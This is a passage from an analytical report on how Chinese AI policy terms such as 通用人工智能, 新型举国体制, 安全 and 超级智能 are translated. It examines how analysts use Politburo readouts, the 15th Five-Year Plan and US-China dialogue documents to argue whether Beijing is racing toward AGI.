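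Costigan also takes "pathways" to imply a longer-term goal. That is hard to reconcile with her translation, since companies in China were already selling general-purpose models by March 2026. Her broader conclusion still holds, because officials can consider an ambitious technology worth studying without making the country's future depend on it.

Johnson quotes the item on robots and brain-like computing in Beijing's measures of May 2023 as 探索通用人工智能新路径, "exploring new paths toward AGI". The Five-Year Plan's clause uses the same verb and noun, with 发展 ("development") in place of 新 ("new"). The national planners may well have also meant a search for technical alternatives to ever larger language models, which would fit the State Council's "multi-path technology exploration" of the previous August. The similar wording is weak evidence at best, since "explore paths" is a stock phrase in Chinese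 policy writing.

The plan also gives general AI a lower priority than the other topics in the industry ministry's 2023 call. Triolo notes that the planners name robots, especially humanoid ones, among the critical strategic industries. They put embodied intelligence in the same tier as brain-computer interfaces, quantum technology, 6G and nuclear fusion, and they promise this tier demonstration programmes, testing bases and shared investment risk. General AI is not in the tier. The plan treats it as a question to look into, although the 2023 call listed it alongside humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces.

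The plan does provide money and equipment that AGI research could use. Triolo lists national computing clusters, government purchases of computing services and national collections of training data. These serve all kinds of AI, and nothing ties them to the clause on AGI. Ben Murphy of CSET, writing in the same DigiChina forum, called the plan "long on aspirations and short on specifics" even on subjects that get far more space than AGI.

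Lower-ranking writers have continued to use the term in 2026. Chan mentions a January report by CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, that discusses AGI explicitly. On 9 January the People's Daily printed a dialogue between its commentator Peng Fei and the AI researcher Zeng Yi, who heads a safety institute in Beijing. Peng and Zeng (2026) distinguish general AI (通用人工智能) from superintelligence (超级人工智能). Peng observes that people discuss general AI with enthusiasm, and the dangers the two then consider are those of superintelligence. Peng complains that some developed countries have "the accelerator to the floor" (油门踩到底). Zeng warns against an "arms race" and would prefer to slow down a little and get safety right.

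The dialogue appeared in a Party newspaper and does not bind any official, but it is a useful guide to usage because it presents general AI as welcome and only something beyond it as alarming. In such a text, 通用人工智能 does not mean a machine that could overpower its makers, which has a different Chinese term.

### How often, at what rank and with what money

China's top authorities rarely use the term "general AI". The Politburo used it in one sentence in 2023, and planners used it in one clause in 2026. Between those dates, the State Council left it out of its main AI policy. Neither mention came with a budget, a deadline or an agency in charge.

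Cities and provinces used the term "general AI" more freely, especially in 2023, and backed it with resources. Beijing offered computing time and Anhui offered subsidies. These mostly went to large models and their applications, which were also the main focus of the industry ministry's projects.

The clearest exception is Zhu Songchun's institute in Beijing, where the state supports work on human-like AI under the name 通用人工智能. Its joint laboratory with Peking University has a central-government designation, which few research groups get. According to the institute's July 2026 brochure, a joint programme to train specialists in general AI started in 2023 with the education ministry's support, and the Beijing government's 2024 work report mentioned Tong Tong, the institute's virtual girl. The institute is therefore better evidence than the Politburo's sentence that Chinese public bodies fund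 research on AGI in the demanding sense.

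## Which other translated terms change the reading of Chinese AI policy?

Besides 通用人工智能, other terms affect what English readers think about how the Chinese government pursues its goals and which dangers it sees. Two, 新型举国体制 and 安全, appear in many Chinese policy texts. A newer dispute began in September 2026, when Washington and Beijing announced the same talks under different names.

### 新型举国体制: a mobilised nation or a management structure

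新型举国体制 literally combines "new-type", "whole-country" and "system", in the sense of a set of institutions. The usual English is "new whole-of-nation system". CSET's translators write "new structure for leveraging national capabilities", according to an editor's note to DigiChina's 2025 specialist forum, *Xi’s Message to the Politburo on AI*. Matthew Johnson of the Jamestown Foundation prefers "new national system". The same wording appears in the USCC's 2024 endnotes, so it is not just a translation software error.

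In English, "whole-of-nation" suggests that a country has dropped its other business for one purpose. An American who has just read the Commission's call for a "Manhattan Project-like program" could easily conclude that China already has one. The association has some historical basis. China tested its first atomic bomb under Mao, in 1964, and Johnson writes in *How Xi’s ‘New National System’ Centralizes Innovation to Counter Tech Containment* that the Party presents the whole-of-nation system as a modern version of the Mao-era practice of concentrating national resources to "accomplish big things" (成大事).

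But the Manhattan Project had one product and one organisation in charge, and the Chinese phrase implies neither. Officials use it to describe a general way of working on technologies they consider vital. At the Politburo's April 2025 session on AI, the core technologies Xi wanted China to master were high-end chips and basic software.

The phrase also leaves a large role to companies. Kristy Loke, writing in the DigiChina forum, describes a balance in which the government provides organisation and resources but accepts that the market delivers breakthroughs in core technology. She adds that since ChatGPT the government has worked on market reform and wider access to computing power and data, and has not put key resources behind "handpicked AGI champions". Johnson is much more suspicious of Beijing than Loke, but he agrees on this point. The Jamestown Foundation explainer describes the system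 as "not a new label for central planning" and includes business initiative and market incentives in it. But its headline describes the system as centralising innovation, and many readers will see only the headline.

The state also has trouble concentrating resources. IGCC and MERICS's *Whole-of-Nation Innovation* (2024), a joint paper by a University of California institute and a Berlin think tank on China, finds that official calls for a whole-of-nation effort are mainly meant to direct researchers and businesses towards the state's technological priorities. The paper says that Chinese universities are too far removed from industry for this to work smoothly, and that Beijing has been much better at steering industrial development than research. If that is right, "whole-of-nation" partly describes an ambition that officials have had trouble fulfilling.

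CSET's version avoids the false picture of a wartime project, but "leveraging national capabilities" could describe a reform of government purchasing. It omits the appeal to the whole country in 举国, which Chinese officials presumably chose for its mobilising tone. Johnson, who allows for the market's role, still calls the system "a doctrine of national mobilization". RAND, in a study covering developments up to March 2026, finds that industrial policy under Xi has shifted from growth and catching up towards national security, self-reliance and leadership at the frontier, and that the Party-state has overhauled institutions and financing to direct money to priority industries. A reader who knew only CSET's wording might underestimate both the mobilising tone and these policy changes.

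"New whole-of-nation system" is therefore the better translation, as long as the writer explains that companies do much of the work. If a high-ranking text applied the phrase to 通用人工智能 (general AI), that would be strong evidence for the race claim, because the state would be promising to concentrate resources on it. Neither the Politburo's 2023 sentence on general AI nor the clause in the 15th Five-Year Plan contains the phrase.

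### 安全: safety or security

Chinese uses 安全 for both "safety", which is mostly protection against accidents, and "security", which is mostly protection against people who mean harm. Some translators write "security" every time, which is consistent but often misleading.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about the risks of AI, joined a forum discussion of the DigiChina commentary on the 2017 plan in August 2017. He complained that the English translation always used "security" in the part about supervising AI, whatever the context. He then translated that part himself, and in his version the government is to "construct an AI safety monitoring and early warning mechanism" (构建人工智能安全监测预警机制). With "safety", officials would be collecting warnings about AI systems that go wrong, much as aviation regulators collect reports of near misses. If the word is "security", they seem to be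 looking for threats to the state, and "monitoring" starts to sound like surveillance.

The context only partly supports Wei Dai's complaint. The sentence containing this clause begins with AI's impact on 国家安全, which can only mean "national security", and on the protection of secrets. Wei Dai himself translates 安全 in that sentence first as "security", then as "safety and security", and then as "safety". The rest of the passage supports him more clearly. It covers AI's effects on jobs and social ethics, the abuse of personal data, and tests for risk, uncertainty and interpretability (how far people can understand why a system does what it does). A safety regulator would handle most of these. The Chinese state may well have wanted both kinds of protection from one system, and the word 安全 allowed the drafters to ask for both at once.

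The 2017 translators did use "safety" elsewhere, such as for the rules on self-driving cars and service robots. They also wrote that China would study "robot alienation and safety supervision" with other countries. "Alienation" is the standard translation of 异化 in Marxist writing, and one reader supposed that the plan meant workers who lose their jobs to robots. Wei Dai guessed that the drafters meant robots that develop alien values, since the characters literally mean "different" and "transform". He found few other uses of the phrase, so neither reading has much evidence. If Wei Dai is right, though, the State Council was already asking in 2017 for research on machines that turn against human intentions, and the English translation obscured this.

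A similar problem affects a slogan that Chinese leaders have repeated since 2018, that AI should be 安全、可靠、可控. DigiChina translated it in 2018 as "secure, reliable, and controllable". In DigiChina's 2025 forum, Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI wrote "safe, reliable, and controllable" and cited the slogan as evidence that the leadership's interest in AI safety is not new. The editor kept their wording but noted that "secure" is also possible and that the right translation depends on context. A few months later, DigiChina's *How China talks about ‘agentic AI’* (2025) used "safe/secure", which shows readers that 安全 can mean either.

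The last word of the slogan, 可控 ("controllable"), also occurs in 自主可控, which Xi used at the April 2025 session to describe the hardware and software that China should build. According to the forum's editor, 自主 there clearly means free of foreign dependence or interference, so the control is China's control over its own supplies. In the slogan, 可控 more naturally means that people can control the AI. A writer who uses "secure" and gives 可控 the sense it has in 自主可控 can turn a statement about safe AI into one about keeping foreigners out.

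Chinese state media are no more consistent than foreign translators in how they translate 安全. On 19 November 2026, Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should 防范人工智能安全风险, according to Xinhua's Chinese readout. The Global Times article *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) translates this as "safety risks", but Xinhua's English version, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), has "security risks". An American who read only the second version might think Xi was worried about hackers or spies. In the next clause Xi asks for AI to stay under human control at all times, so "safety" is probably closer, though it may not cover everything he meant.

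### 超级智能: one dialogue with two names

After Xi's state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September 2026, each government published a list of results. The American list is a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes its sentences on AI. The Chinese list, which the state broadcaster CCTV published in full, has eight points, with AI in the seventh.

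| | American fact sheet | Chinese list |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | 中美人工智能对话, "China-US AI dialogue" |
| What the two sides did | "Established" it | Agreed to establish it (同意建立) |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next meeting | By November 2026 | In November |
| Warning channel | For "SI incidents" | For AI incidents (人工智能事件) |
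| Agreement to say "super intelligence" | Yes | Not mentioned |

Apart from the last row, the two lists match almost clause for clause. The negotiators had evidently agreed on what the talks would cover and let each side choose its own name for them. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), the agency's first report in English, also uses the phrase "a dialogue on artificial intelligence".

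When a reporter asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry about the American term, the ministry answered 中方重视美方的立场，也尊重美方的提法 ("China attaches importance to the American position and respects the American wording"). The Politburo used the same verb, 重视 ("attach importance to"), about general AI in 2023, but here it is a courtesy. The spokesperson added that AI is still developing and that the parties could discuss it further and seek consensus. Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026) translates 尊重美方的提法 as "respects their choice of the term", which makes it even clearer that the choice was Washington's.

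This is hard to reconcile with the fact sheet, in which the two leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". A government that had agreed would have little need to respect the other side's wording or look for consensus. Trump's account was also weaker than his staff's. He wrote only that Xi "seemed to like" the new name, in a social media post quoted in NDTV Profit's *China-US AI Talks*. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he repeated after the Shenzhen meeting that Xi liked it. He also announced "joint guardrails" on AI without giving details. Xi may have said something polite in private, but no Chinese text shows that he adopted the term.

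The Chinese name needs no special explanation, because Beijing kept its usual word, 人工智能. Li Yan, who directs an institute for technology and cybersecurity at a Chinese state think tank, wrote in the Hong Kong outlet HK01 that the dialogue continues one that Xi and Joe Biden agreed on in San Francisco in 2023. That was already an intergovernmental dialogue on 人工智能. Three days after the visit, the ministry's spokesman Guo Jiakun still used the older name, 人工智能政府间对话, according to the Hong Kong agency ET Net.

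The American fact sheet uses "super intelligence" as an unusual name for AI in general, not in the sense AI researchers give the word. Trump wants the term in all US documents because he thinks it is "much more accurate" and that "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), from the US government broadcaster VOA, also explains the term as what people commonly call AI. So neither the fact sheet nor the Chinese list shows whether China agreed to talks about machines that surpass humans. In Reuters' *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a practical agenda: warning each other of serious incidents, comparing ways to test advanced models before release, and keeping people in command of the technology.

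The difference suggests that Chinese officials would not let a foreign leader rename the technology in their own documents, but did not want to embarrass him either. They may also have had a practical objection. 超级智能 already means superintelligence in the researchers' sense, so using it for all AI would apply it even to the factory software in the AI+ policy.

Xinhua's Chinese readout of the November meeting in Shenzhen uses 人工智能 (artificial intelligence) for Xi's remarks but 超级智能 (superintelligence) in its paraphrase of Trump's, in a list of fields for cooperation that also includes farm products and energy. The Russian outlet Sputnik's Chinese account of the September talks still used 人工智能 for Trump's remarks. The newer wording can also mislead people who search Chinese official websites for 超级智能. They will now find this readout, but the word there is Trump's, and he means ordinary AI.

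English texts can mislead in the same way. VOA reports that Mao Ning, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokeswoman, said SI should benefit all humanity, which makes it seem that Beijing has adopted the term. She almost certainly said 人工智能 (artificial intelligence). VOA's reporters appear to replace "AI" with "SI" when they paraphrase but keep "AI" in direct quotations. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* uses "SI" when paraphrasing an American expert but quotes him saying "AI mistakes". Later in the same article, a member of Congress calls for a ban on "artificial superintelligence", and she does mean machines beyond human ability.

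That article's headline also reports an agreement that humans must always take part in military decisions involving AI, but the source is a CNBC interview with Bessent, and VOA notes that neither side put the agreement in a written statement. The Chinese readout contains only Xi's general call to keep AI under human control, with no mention of the military. As with the supposed agreement on "super intelligence", the claim about what China accepted comes only from the American side.

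## How do analysts reach opposite conclusions from the same documents?

Translation explains only part of the disagreement about China and AGI. Analysts who read Chinese well, or who use the same English translation, can still draw opposite conclusions from one short text, as they did after the Politburo's study session on AI on 25 April 2025.

### One readout and its readers

At a study session, the Politburo hears a lecture from an expert, discusses it and then listens to Xi. According to ChinaTalk's post on the April session, a professor who lectured in 2013 said his preparation took more than three months, and there can be three rehearsals. The lecture stays private, and outsiders get only Xinhua's summary of Xi's remarks.

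In the Chinese readout, Xi begins with the new whole-of-nation system, self-reliance and applications. He then covers, in order, basic theory, chips and software; China's data and industry; policy support and education; risks; and cooperation with other countries. The terms general AI (通用人工智能) and strong AI (强人工智能) do not appear, and neither does the United States. DigiChina's forum collected specialists' comments on the readout the following week, and Matthew Johnson used it in his brief for the Jamestown Foundation that October.

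| Reader | What he or she relied on | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Triolo | The call to master chips and basic software | "game on for AI supremacy" |
| Kristy Loke | The whole-of-nation system and the stress on applications | A contest that China can win by adopting AI, instead of a race to AGI |
| Helen Toner | The absence of AGI, large models and agents | Little change in the Party's message |
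| Johanna Costigan | The phrase "paradigm shift" | Tacit support for AGI, if it is useful and safe |
| Scott Singer | The phrase "unprecedented risks and challenges" | Xi's most direct statement on AI safety so far |
| Johnson | The phrase 占领先机、赢得优势 (roughly, get in first and win the advantage) | A "tacit endorsement" of AGI |

Triolo's evidence supports much of what he says. A government that wants its own chips and software is plainly worried about American export controls. "Supremacy" is a bigger claim, because a country can want independence from foreign suppliers without wanting to beat them. The phrase Johnson used, which comes one sentence earlier in the document, would have supported that claim better. CSET translates it as "seize this critical moment and win superiority", though 优势, the word it translates as "superiority", can also mean an ordinary advantage. Triolo mentions AGI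 only as something Chinese leaders increasingly think the Americans are racing for.

The same sentence counts against Loke's reading, because in it Xi says that winning the advantage requires breakthroughs in basic theory, methods and tools. He turns to adoption in the next paragraph, as an area where China is already strong. Loke also relies on Xi's "Four Orientations" of 2020, a formula for what science should serve, which she summarises as economic transformation and value creation. The four are the world's scientific frontier, the economy, the country's major needs and people's health, so her summary leaves out the frontier. Her best evidence is the headline, since many officials will have read little else. It includes 突出应用导向, roughly "give prominence to applications". The official English version, Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy and orderly development of AI* (2025), has "prioritize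 practical application", which makes research sound more secondary than it does in Chinese.

Toner, then CSET's director of strategy, noticed that AGI is missing, but she also lists generative AI, large language models, reasoning models and agents as missing. Chinese officials had been regulating generative AI since 2023, and Xi had met DeepSeek's founder only weeks earlier, so they were obviously interested in it. Toner makes this point herself. Anyone who cites her as evidence that the leaders don't care about AGI goes further than she did.

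Toner also read meaning into the choice of lecturer. Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University works on computer vision and pattern recognition, which she took as a sign that the Politburo was not especially interested in newer developments. ChinaTalk's post has a longer profile of him. Since at least 2016, Zheng has said that AI faces three challenges, which are learning without teachers, understanding the world as humans do, and having self-awareness and emotions. A writer looking for signs that the Politburo is interested in AGI could quote the last of these. Since nobody outside the session knows what Zheng told the leaders, his career is weak evidence for either view.

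Costigan's phrase comes from a sentence about using AI to lead a paradigm shift in scientific research, so the shift Xi wants is in how scientists work. Her conclusion is plausible, but it rests more on other Chinese writing, including a *People's Daily* article from March 2025 that uses the phrase in several senses. Singer's conclusion is the safest of the six, although two other contributors, Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou, pointed out that Xi does not name a particular technology or danger.

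On the question of a race to AGI, ChinaTalk called the session "a continuation of ambiguity". The readout gave applications more prominence than the readout of the 2018 session on AI did, and no single technical goal stood out. But Xi also wanted overall planning of computing infrastructure, which a push for AGI would need. The text probably can't show whether such a push is intended.

### Johnson's case for a top priority

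Johnson calls the pursuit of AGI "a top-priority project" of the Party's technology planners. The best part of his argument is his reply to sceptics like Loke, who often treat the emphasis on applications as evidence against an interest in AGI. He argues that the Party sees the two as supporting each other. In this view, wide use of AI brings growth and legitimacy now, and frontier research may later produce general AI under Chinese control.

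The official texts partly support Johnson. In DigiChina's translation of the 2018 readout, Xi wants innovation and industrial application to "mutually support each other", and in 2025 he asked for both again. Johnson can also point to institutions such as Zhu Songchun's institute in Beijing and an AGI software centre that the Chinese Academy of Sciences set up in 2024. So Beijing may want both AI in every factory and AGI. But to show that AGI is a top priority, Johnson needs texts in which the leadership asks for it, and his brief is much weaker on this point.

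Johnson writes that Xi's 2018 remarks "presupposed AGI ambitions even if the term itself was not used". This reading depends on treating the 2017 plan's list of research topics as a definition of "new-generation AI", a phrase officials use constantly. On that definition, almost any speech on AI becomes a speech about AGI. Xi did urge scientists to charge into the "no man's land" at the frontier and make disruptive breakthroughs in theory, but he also spoke at length about industrial upgrading, schools, hospitals, housing and care for the elderly. The speech makes good sense as a speech about the machine learning of 2018, which it would not if it really presupposed AGI.

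AGI is more likely to have come up in Gao Wen's lecture at that session. According to ChinaTalk, he co-wrote a paper in 2021 on the security risks of AGI. But his lecture, like Zheng's, is not public.

Johnson's main evidence from a ministry in 2025 is the June meeting on 通用大模型 (general-purpose large models), which he treats as a step towards AGI. By his own account, the rest of the agenda covered smarter manufacturing, open-source communities and tools for detecting deepfakes. Similarly, he describes the "AI-native enterprises" in the AI+ Opinions as having operating logics "rooted in general intelligence", but the Chinese he prints, 智能原生企业, has no word for "general". He also writes of "AGI-adjacent capabilities" and "applied AGI". Together, these phrases can make a policy for spreading existing AI look like a policy for AGI.

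Johnson next cites Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, who said that AGI is a certainty. Johnson says this and DeepSeek's success show that "the Party-state now views general intelligence as both attainable and necessary", but Wu runs a private company that sells computing power. Johnson also quotes a condensed version of the remark. In the longer passage that Chan reproduces, Wu says that AGI has become a certainty 在行业看来, "in the industry's view". Chan instead uses the speech to show how differently executives and officials talk. Wu's actual words support Chan's reading better, since he speaks for his industry and not for the government.

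Johnson's brief argues that AGI moved from "implicit objective to explicit policy goal". His mistaken claim that early policy never named 通用人工智能 supports that argument and hides a trend in the other direction. The State Council used the term in 2017 but not in the AI+ Opinions, and the Politburo used it in April 2023 but, as far as the readout shows, not at the study session two years later. Johnson never cites the Politburo's 2023 sentence, even though it would have been his best evidence.

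The term returned in the 15th Five-Year Plan five months after his brief, so he may be right about the direction. But the plan mentions it only in half a sentence about exploring paths, which falls well short of making it a top priority.

### The sceptics and the *People's Daily*

ChinaTalk's staged debate and Chan both use the 2023 *People's Daily* opinion piece as evidence that the Politburo meant something modest by "general AI". Their readings are not independent, since Chan cites ChinaTalk for the claim that the piece clarified the Politburo's term.

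Neither Chan nor the ChinaTalk debate discusses the newspaper's remark that general AI is "also called strong AI". Chan includes the remark, but the Skeptic leaves it out when paraphrasing the article and the Believer never mentions it, so someone who reads only the debate won't know it exists.

A sceptic could point to the newspaper's modest example, which counts somewhat against the idea that the Politburo had superhuman machines in mind. But the example doesn't justify the Skeptic's claim that "Nobody in Zhongnanhai is feeling the AGI" (Zhongnanhai is the leadership's compound in Beijing), because a newspaper article can't show what the leaders privately expected. The Skeptic also cites the remark that general AI was in its early stages, but in 2023 that was true in either sense of the term.

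The Believer's best reply is *Seizing the Historic Opportunity for the Development of Artificial Intelligence*, Gao Wen's article in the *People's Daily* of 24 February 2025, which describes a move from weak to strong AI. It is somewhat more than a scientist's private opinion, because the newspaper ran it in a series on studying Xi Jinping Thought, with a subtitle about deeply understanding Xi's statements on AI. But it appeared on page 9 under Gao's own name and job titles, and the sentences that ChinaTalk quotes give no date for strong AI.

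The Skeptic doesn't respond to Gao's article and turns instead to the industry ministry's small data centres. But the Skeptic had treated an earlier opinion piece in the same newspaper as the official clarification. If that piece shows what the leadership meant in 2023, Gao's article should be at least some evidence of what it meant in 2025. Dismissing Gao as only one scientist would also be a reason to dismiss the earlier piece as only one newspaper article.

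Chan argues more broadly that Chinese policymakers see AI as a powerful general-purpose technology, like electricity or the internet, rather than a break in human history. He doesn't discuss the grandest language in the AI+ Opinions, which Johnson quotes. In that passage, the State Council uses Marxist terms, expecting a "revolutionary leap in productive forces" (what an economy can produce) and deep changes in the relations of production (how people own and organise the work). This language doesn't refute Chan, because a Marxist would describe steam power the same way.

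Xi has since made Chan's comparison. In a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, he introduced AI by recalling the steam engine, electricity and the internet. A few lines later he asked how people should get along with machines when machines begin to think (当机器开始思考). A sceptic could quote the first passage and a believer the second. The second would be more misleading, because it is one of four rhetorical questions, and the others are about algorithms in decision-making, ethics and unequal access.

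### Research institutes and national priorities

*Wuhan's AI Development*, a 2025 CSET paper by Hannas, Chang and Chou, bases its analysis on research institutes rather than leaders' statements. In 2021 Huawei, an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and a development zone in the inland city of Wuhan announced a "General Artificial Intelligence Platform" that would bring AI into local industry, science and commerce. In November 2022 Peking University opened an institute in the same zone, with Zhu Songchun as chief scientist. Its main project is a "large-scale social simulator", a virtual society in which AI agents interact. Zhu presented version 1.0 in October 2024. He wants to use it to study and govern large cities, and the CSET researchers believe its developers also expect the AI to grow more intelligent by learning from realistic surroundings.

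They argue that Americans who watch only large language models will miss this other route to AGI. They also cite a section on "humanlike" learning in the 2025 project guide of the National Natural Science Foundation, the main funder of such research. This is good evidence that Chinese public bodies pay for ambitious research, since programmes with staff and premises are harder to dismiss than slogans.

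Parts of their argument are doubtful, though. They translate the Wuhan platform's aim, 自主可控通用人工智能, as "autonomously controllable AGI", but "general-purpose AI" is at least as good a translation of 通用人工智能 for a platform serving local industry. They also write that the foundation's guide "confirmed" state backing for the social simulator, but the passage they quote is about simulation in general and doesn't mention Wuhan or the project.

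Their largest claim is that DeepSeek's rise confirms a race to AGI between China and the United States, and that the Chinese government shares the goal. DeepSeek's success shows what a company can do, but it isn't evidence of what the government wants. The endnote cites DeepSeek's own page on a website for AI models and an earlier CSET study, *China's Cognitive AI Research*. The summary of that study begins with the 2017 plan, so the claim about the government traces back, at least partly, to one item in the plan's list of research topics.

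Another endnote contains better evidence. A Chinese business newspaper reported in March 2024 that Wu Zhaohui, then a vice minister of science, wanted China to explore general AI by several paths (多路径探索通用人工智能发展). Two years later, the Five-Year Plan used nearly the same words: 探索通用人工智能发展路径 (explore development paths for general AI). The planners may well have taken the idea from the science ministry. If so, "paths" means competing technical routes to something that doesn't exist yet, and the more ambitious reading of the clause becomes a little more likely. Still, Wu was talking about exploring, and the headline gave no deadline.

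Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke look for signs that AGI is a national priority in China and find none. They write that most influential Chinese policy advisers see today's methods as a promising step towards AGI but probably not enough to reach it. The government focuses mainly on adoption and on giving firms of all sizes access to data and computing power. The leadership's 2024 resolution on reform led to an April 2025 law that promised private companies stronger protection, a step that a state about to take over AI development would be unlikely to take. They conclude that the real race is between American companies, which use the threat of Chinese AGI to argue against regulation.

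The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but the article names none of the advisers. Gao Wen, who has briefed the Politburo, seems more optimistic than the group it describes, though he may agree with them about the timing. The article also omits the Politburo's 2023 sentence on general AI, as do the USCC, Lovely and Johnson. Its main claim becomes more confident without new evidence about the leaders' intentions. Near the beginning, China "does not appear to be racing towards AGI", and by the end it "is not presently racing towards AGI".

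The two camps disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they use different standards for what counts as a race to AGI. Hannas and his colleagues require only that state-funded scientists are working on AGI, while Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke look for a national target or a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. State-funded scientists can be pursuing AGI in Wuhan and Beijing without the leadership having ordered a race to build it.

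### Faults on both sides

Writers leave out passages that don't suit them. Rinehart (2025), in *China's AI Strategy*, an American Enterprise Institute article subtitled "Adoption Over AGI", quotes almost all of three paragraphs from the April readout, on data and industry, international cooperation, and policy support. He omits the paragraph on winning the advantage through basic theory and chips. His English text comes from Bill Bishop's newsletter Sinocism, and Bishop had singled out the omitted paragraph as bad news for the American chip company Nvidia. Rinehart does recommend reading the whole translation.

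Johnson does something similar with the 2018 speech. In his English, Xi calls AI a strategic resource for "leapfrog development". The Chinese he prints beside it goes on to mention industrial upgrading and higher productivity (产业优化升级、生产力整体跃升), but his English leaves out these parts, which sound least like AGI.

Even full translations can omit a sentence. In the Chinese readout, Xi praises the leap in China's AI strength, then admits that weaknesses (短板弱项) remain in basic theory and core technologies. CSET's version omits this admission, probably by accident, and moves directly to the need to face "disparities" without specifying them.

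Western writers also tend to ignore rank, which Chinese institutions take seriously. In May 2025 Beijing Institute of Technology (2025) sent its Party branches a reading guide for all staff and students. The April readout is one of 12 required texts. Gao's article heads the optional list, together with an essay on the philosophy of generative AI. A writer who gives the readout and the article equal weight because both came from Party media overlooks this distinction. Eddie Wu's speech would rank lower still, however large his company is.

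Silence is especially hard to interpret, and analysts on both sides take it as support for what they already believe. Johnson takes Xi's silence about AGI in 2018 as assent, while Chan counts the silence of April 2025 among the signs that Beijing isn't focused on AGI. An omission is informative only if the writer had good reason to mention the subject. In 2018 China's leaders were not yet talking about general AI in public, so its absence from Xi's speech shows almost nothing. The April 2025 readout is short and also omits large language models, which the leaders certainly cared about, so its silence on AGI is weak evidence too. The AI+ Opinions are a better test, because they are long, include a paragraph on models, and came out two years after the Politburo had used the term "general AI". The drafters probably left the term out deliberately, but they may only have wanted to keep a policy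 on adoption to its subject.

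## Can public documents show what Beijing intends?

Analysts who disagree about what official texts mean nearly all assume that Chinese leaders publish at least a rough version of their aims. In the forum discussion of Lovely's critique of the USCC, the commenter who dismissed the 2017 plan also doubted this assumption, calling public statements "basically meaningless in such matters". If that is right, better translation would do little to show what Beijing intends.

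### The case for ignoring what Beijing publishes

Chinese public documents would look the same with or without a secret race to build AGI. If the Politburo had decided last year that AGI was close and that whoever built it first would dominate, saying so would invite tighter American chip controls and more American money for the same race. It would make more sense to say that AI is for factories and hospitals and that China opposes unrestrained competition, which is roughly what Chinese officials do write. Even a perfect translation of 通用人工智能 would therefore not show whether Beijing was secretly racing.

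Documents can also go out of date. The commenter doubted that China was racing when Lovely's article came out in November 2024, but thought it might well start in reaction to American calls for a race. On that view, everything Beijing had published by then could be honest and still not show what it wants now.

Another participant went back to Steve Hsu's podcast about his meetings in China. Hsu mentioned national-level plans to build data centres, make the chips for them and power them, so that China would not fall far behind in "the race for AGI or ASI", but said he couldn't share much more. If the useful information is in conversations like these, people won't find it by reading Xinhua.

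But the objection applies equally to public texts that suggest China is racing. Anyone who dismisses contrary documents by saying that China is racing in secret should also stop quoting Gao Wen and the half-sentence in the Five-Year Plan.

### Why a large programme would leave traces

People who think public documents show Beijing's intentions usually argue that Chinese plans work by telling other people what to do. For example, in its notice calling for general AI projects, *关于组织开展2023年未来产业* (2023), the industry ministry asks for nominations, promises to pick up to five finalists for each task and three winners, and urges the nominating bodies to mobilise companies, banks and research institutes. Local governments, state-owned companies and industry associations could all nominate. Guangzhou's industry bureau posted the task list publicly on its website.

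A national push for AGI would require provinces to find land and electricity, companies to give up chips or staff, and universities to move researchers. Beijing probably could not arrange all that without written instructions, some of which would end up on a city website.

Chan adds that officials don't treat the term as a secret. Chongqing has an institute for general AI, and the University of Science and Technology of China in Hefei has just opened a research centre with AGI in its name. He argues that if Beijing wanted to hide its interest, it would probably stop executives from talking about AGI in public.

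The complaint that the 2017 plan is old is also weaker than it was. The "AI megaproject", a national research fund, is one programme under the plan. A 2026 guide for applicants from its office, *新一代人工智能国家科技重大专项2026年度第一批公开项目申报指南*, repeats the plan's 2030 goal almost word for word. So the goal is still in force, though leaders may have added others that they haven't published.

### What the traces leave out

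Public calls for projects exclude secret work by design. Companies that applied in 2023 had to sign a pledge that their submissions contained no state secrets. The title of the 2026 guide describes the projects as 公开, "public" or "open", which suggests that the megaproject also has non-public ones. Some of those may well concern defence, since the guide's overall aims include wider use of AI in that field.

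Military budgets are also hard to interpret. CSET's *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending* has to infer military spending on science from money that the finance ministry includes in its total but doesn't describe. This kind of subtraction gives a rough estimate of the amount but doesn't show what the money buys.

Beijing can also steer companies without publishing anything. In July 2026, The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign use of their best models. Only a handful of Chinese companies can train the most advanced models, so a race could begin with a meeting like that one. Such a meeting might not stay secret for long, though, since these talks leaked.

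A small programme is therefore much easier to hide than a large one. A classified laboratory with a few thousand chips could do serious research without outsiders noticing. An effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project would need hundreds of thousands of chips, and the supply of the best ones to China is watched very closely.

### Chips waiting in Hong Kong

Chan answers the secrecy objection by looking at Beijing's conduct. In February 2026 he suggested watching imports of Nvidia's H200 chips, central control of computing, and support for open models. If Beijing suddenly changed its posture on these, he wrote, "we might want to take notice."

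Nvidia's H200 is an older chip, but it is still better than Chinese chips for training models. Washington agreed in 2025 to let Nvidia sell it to approved Chinese customers. Chan argued that a government sprinting towards AGI would have let in as many H200s as possible, but that Beijing was cautiously balancing imports against the interests of its own chipmakers.

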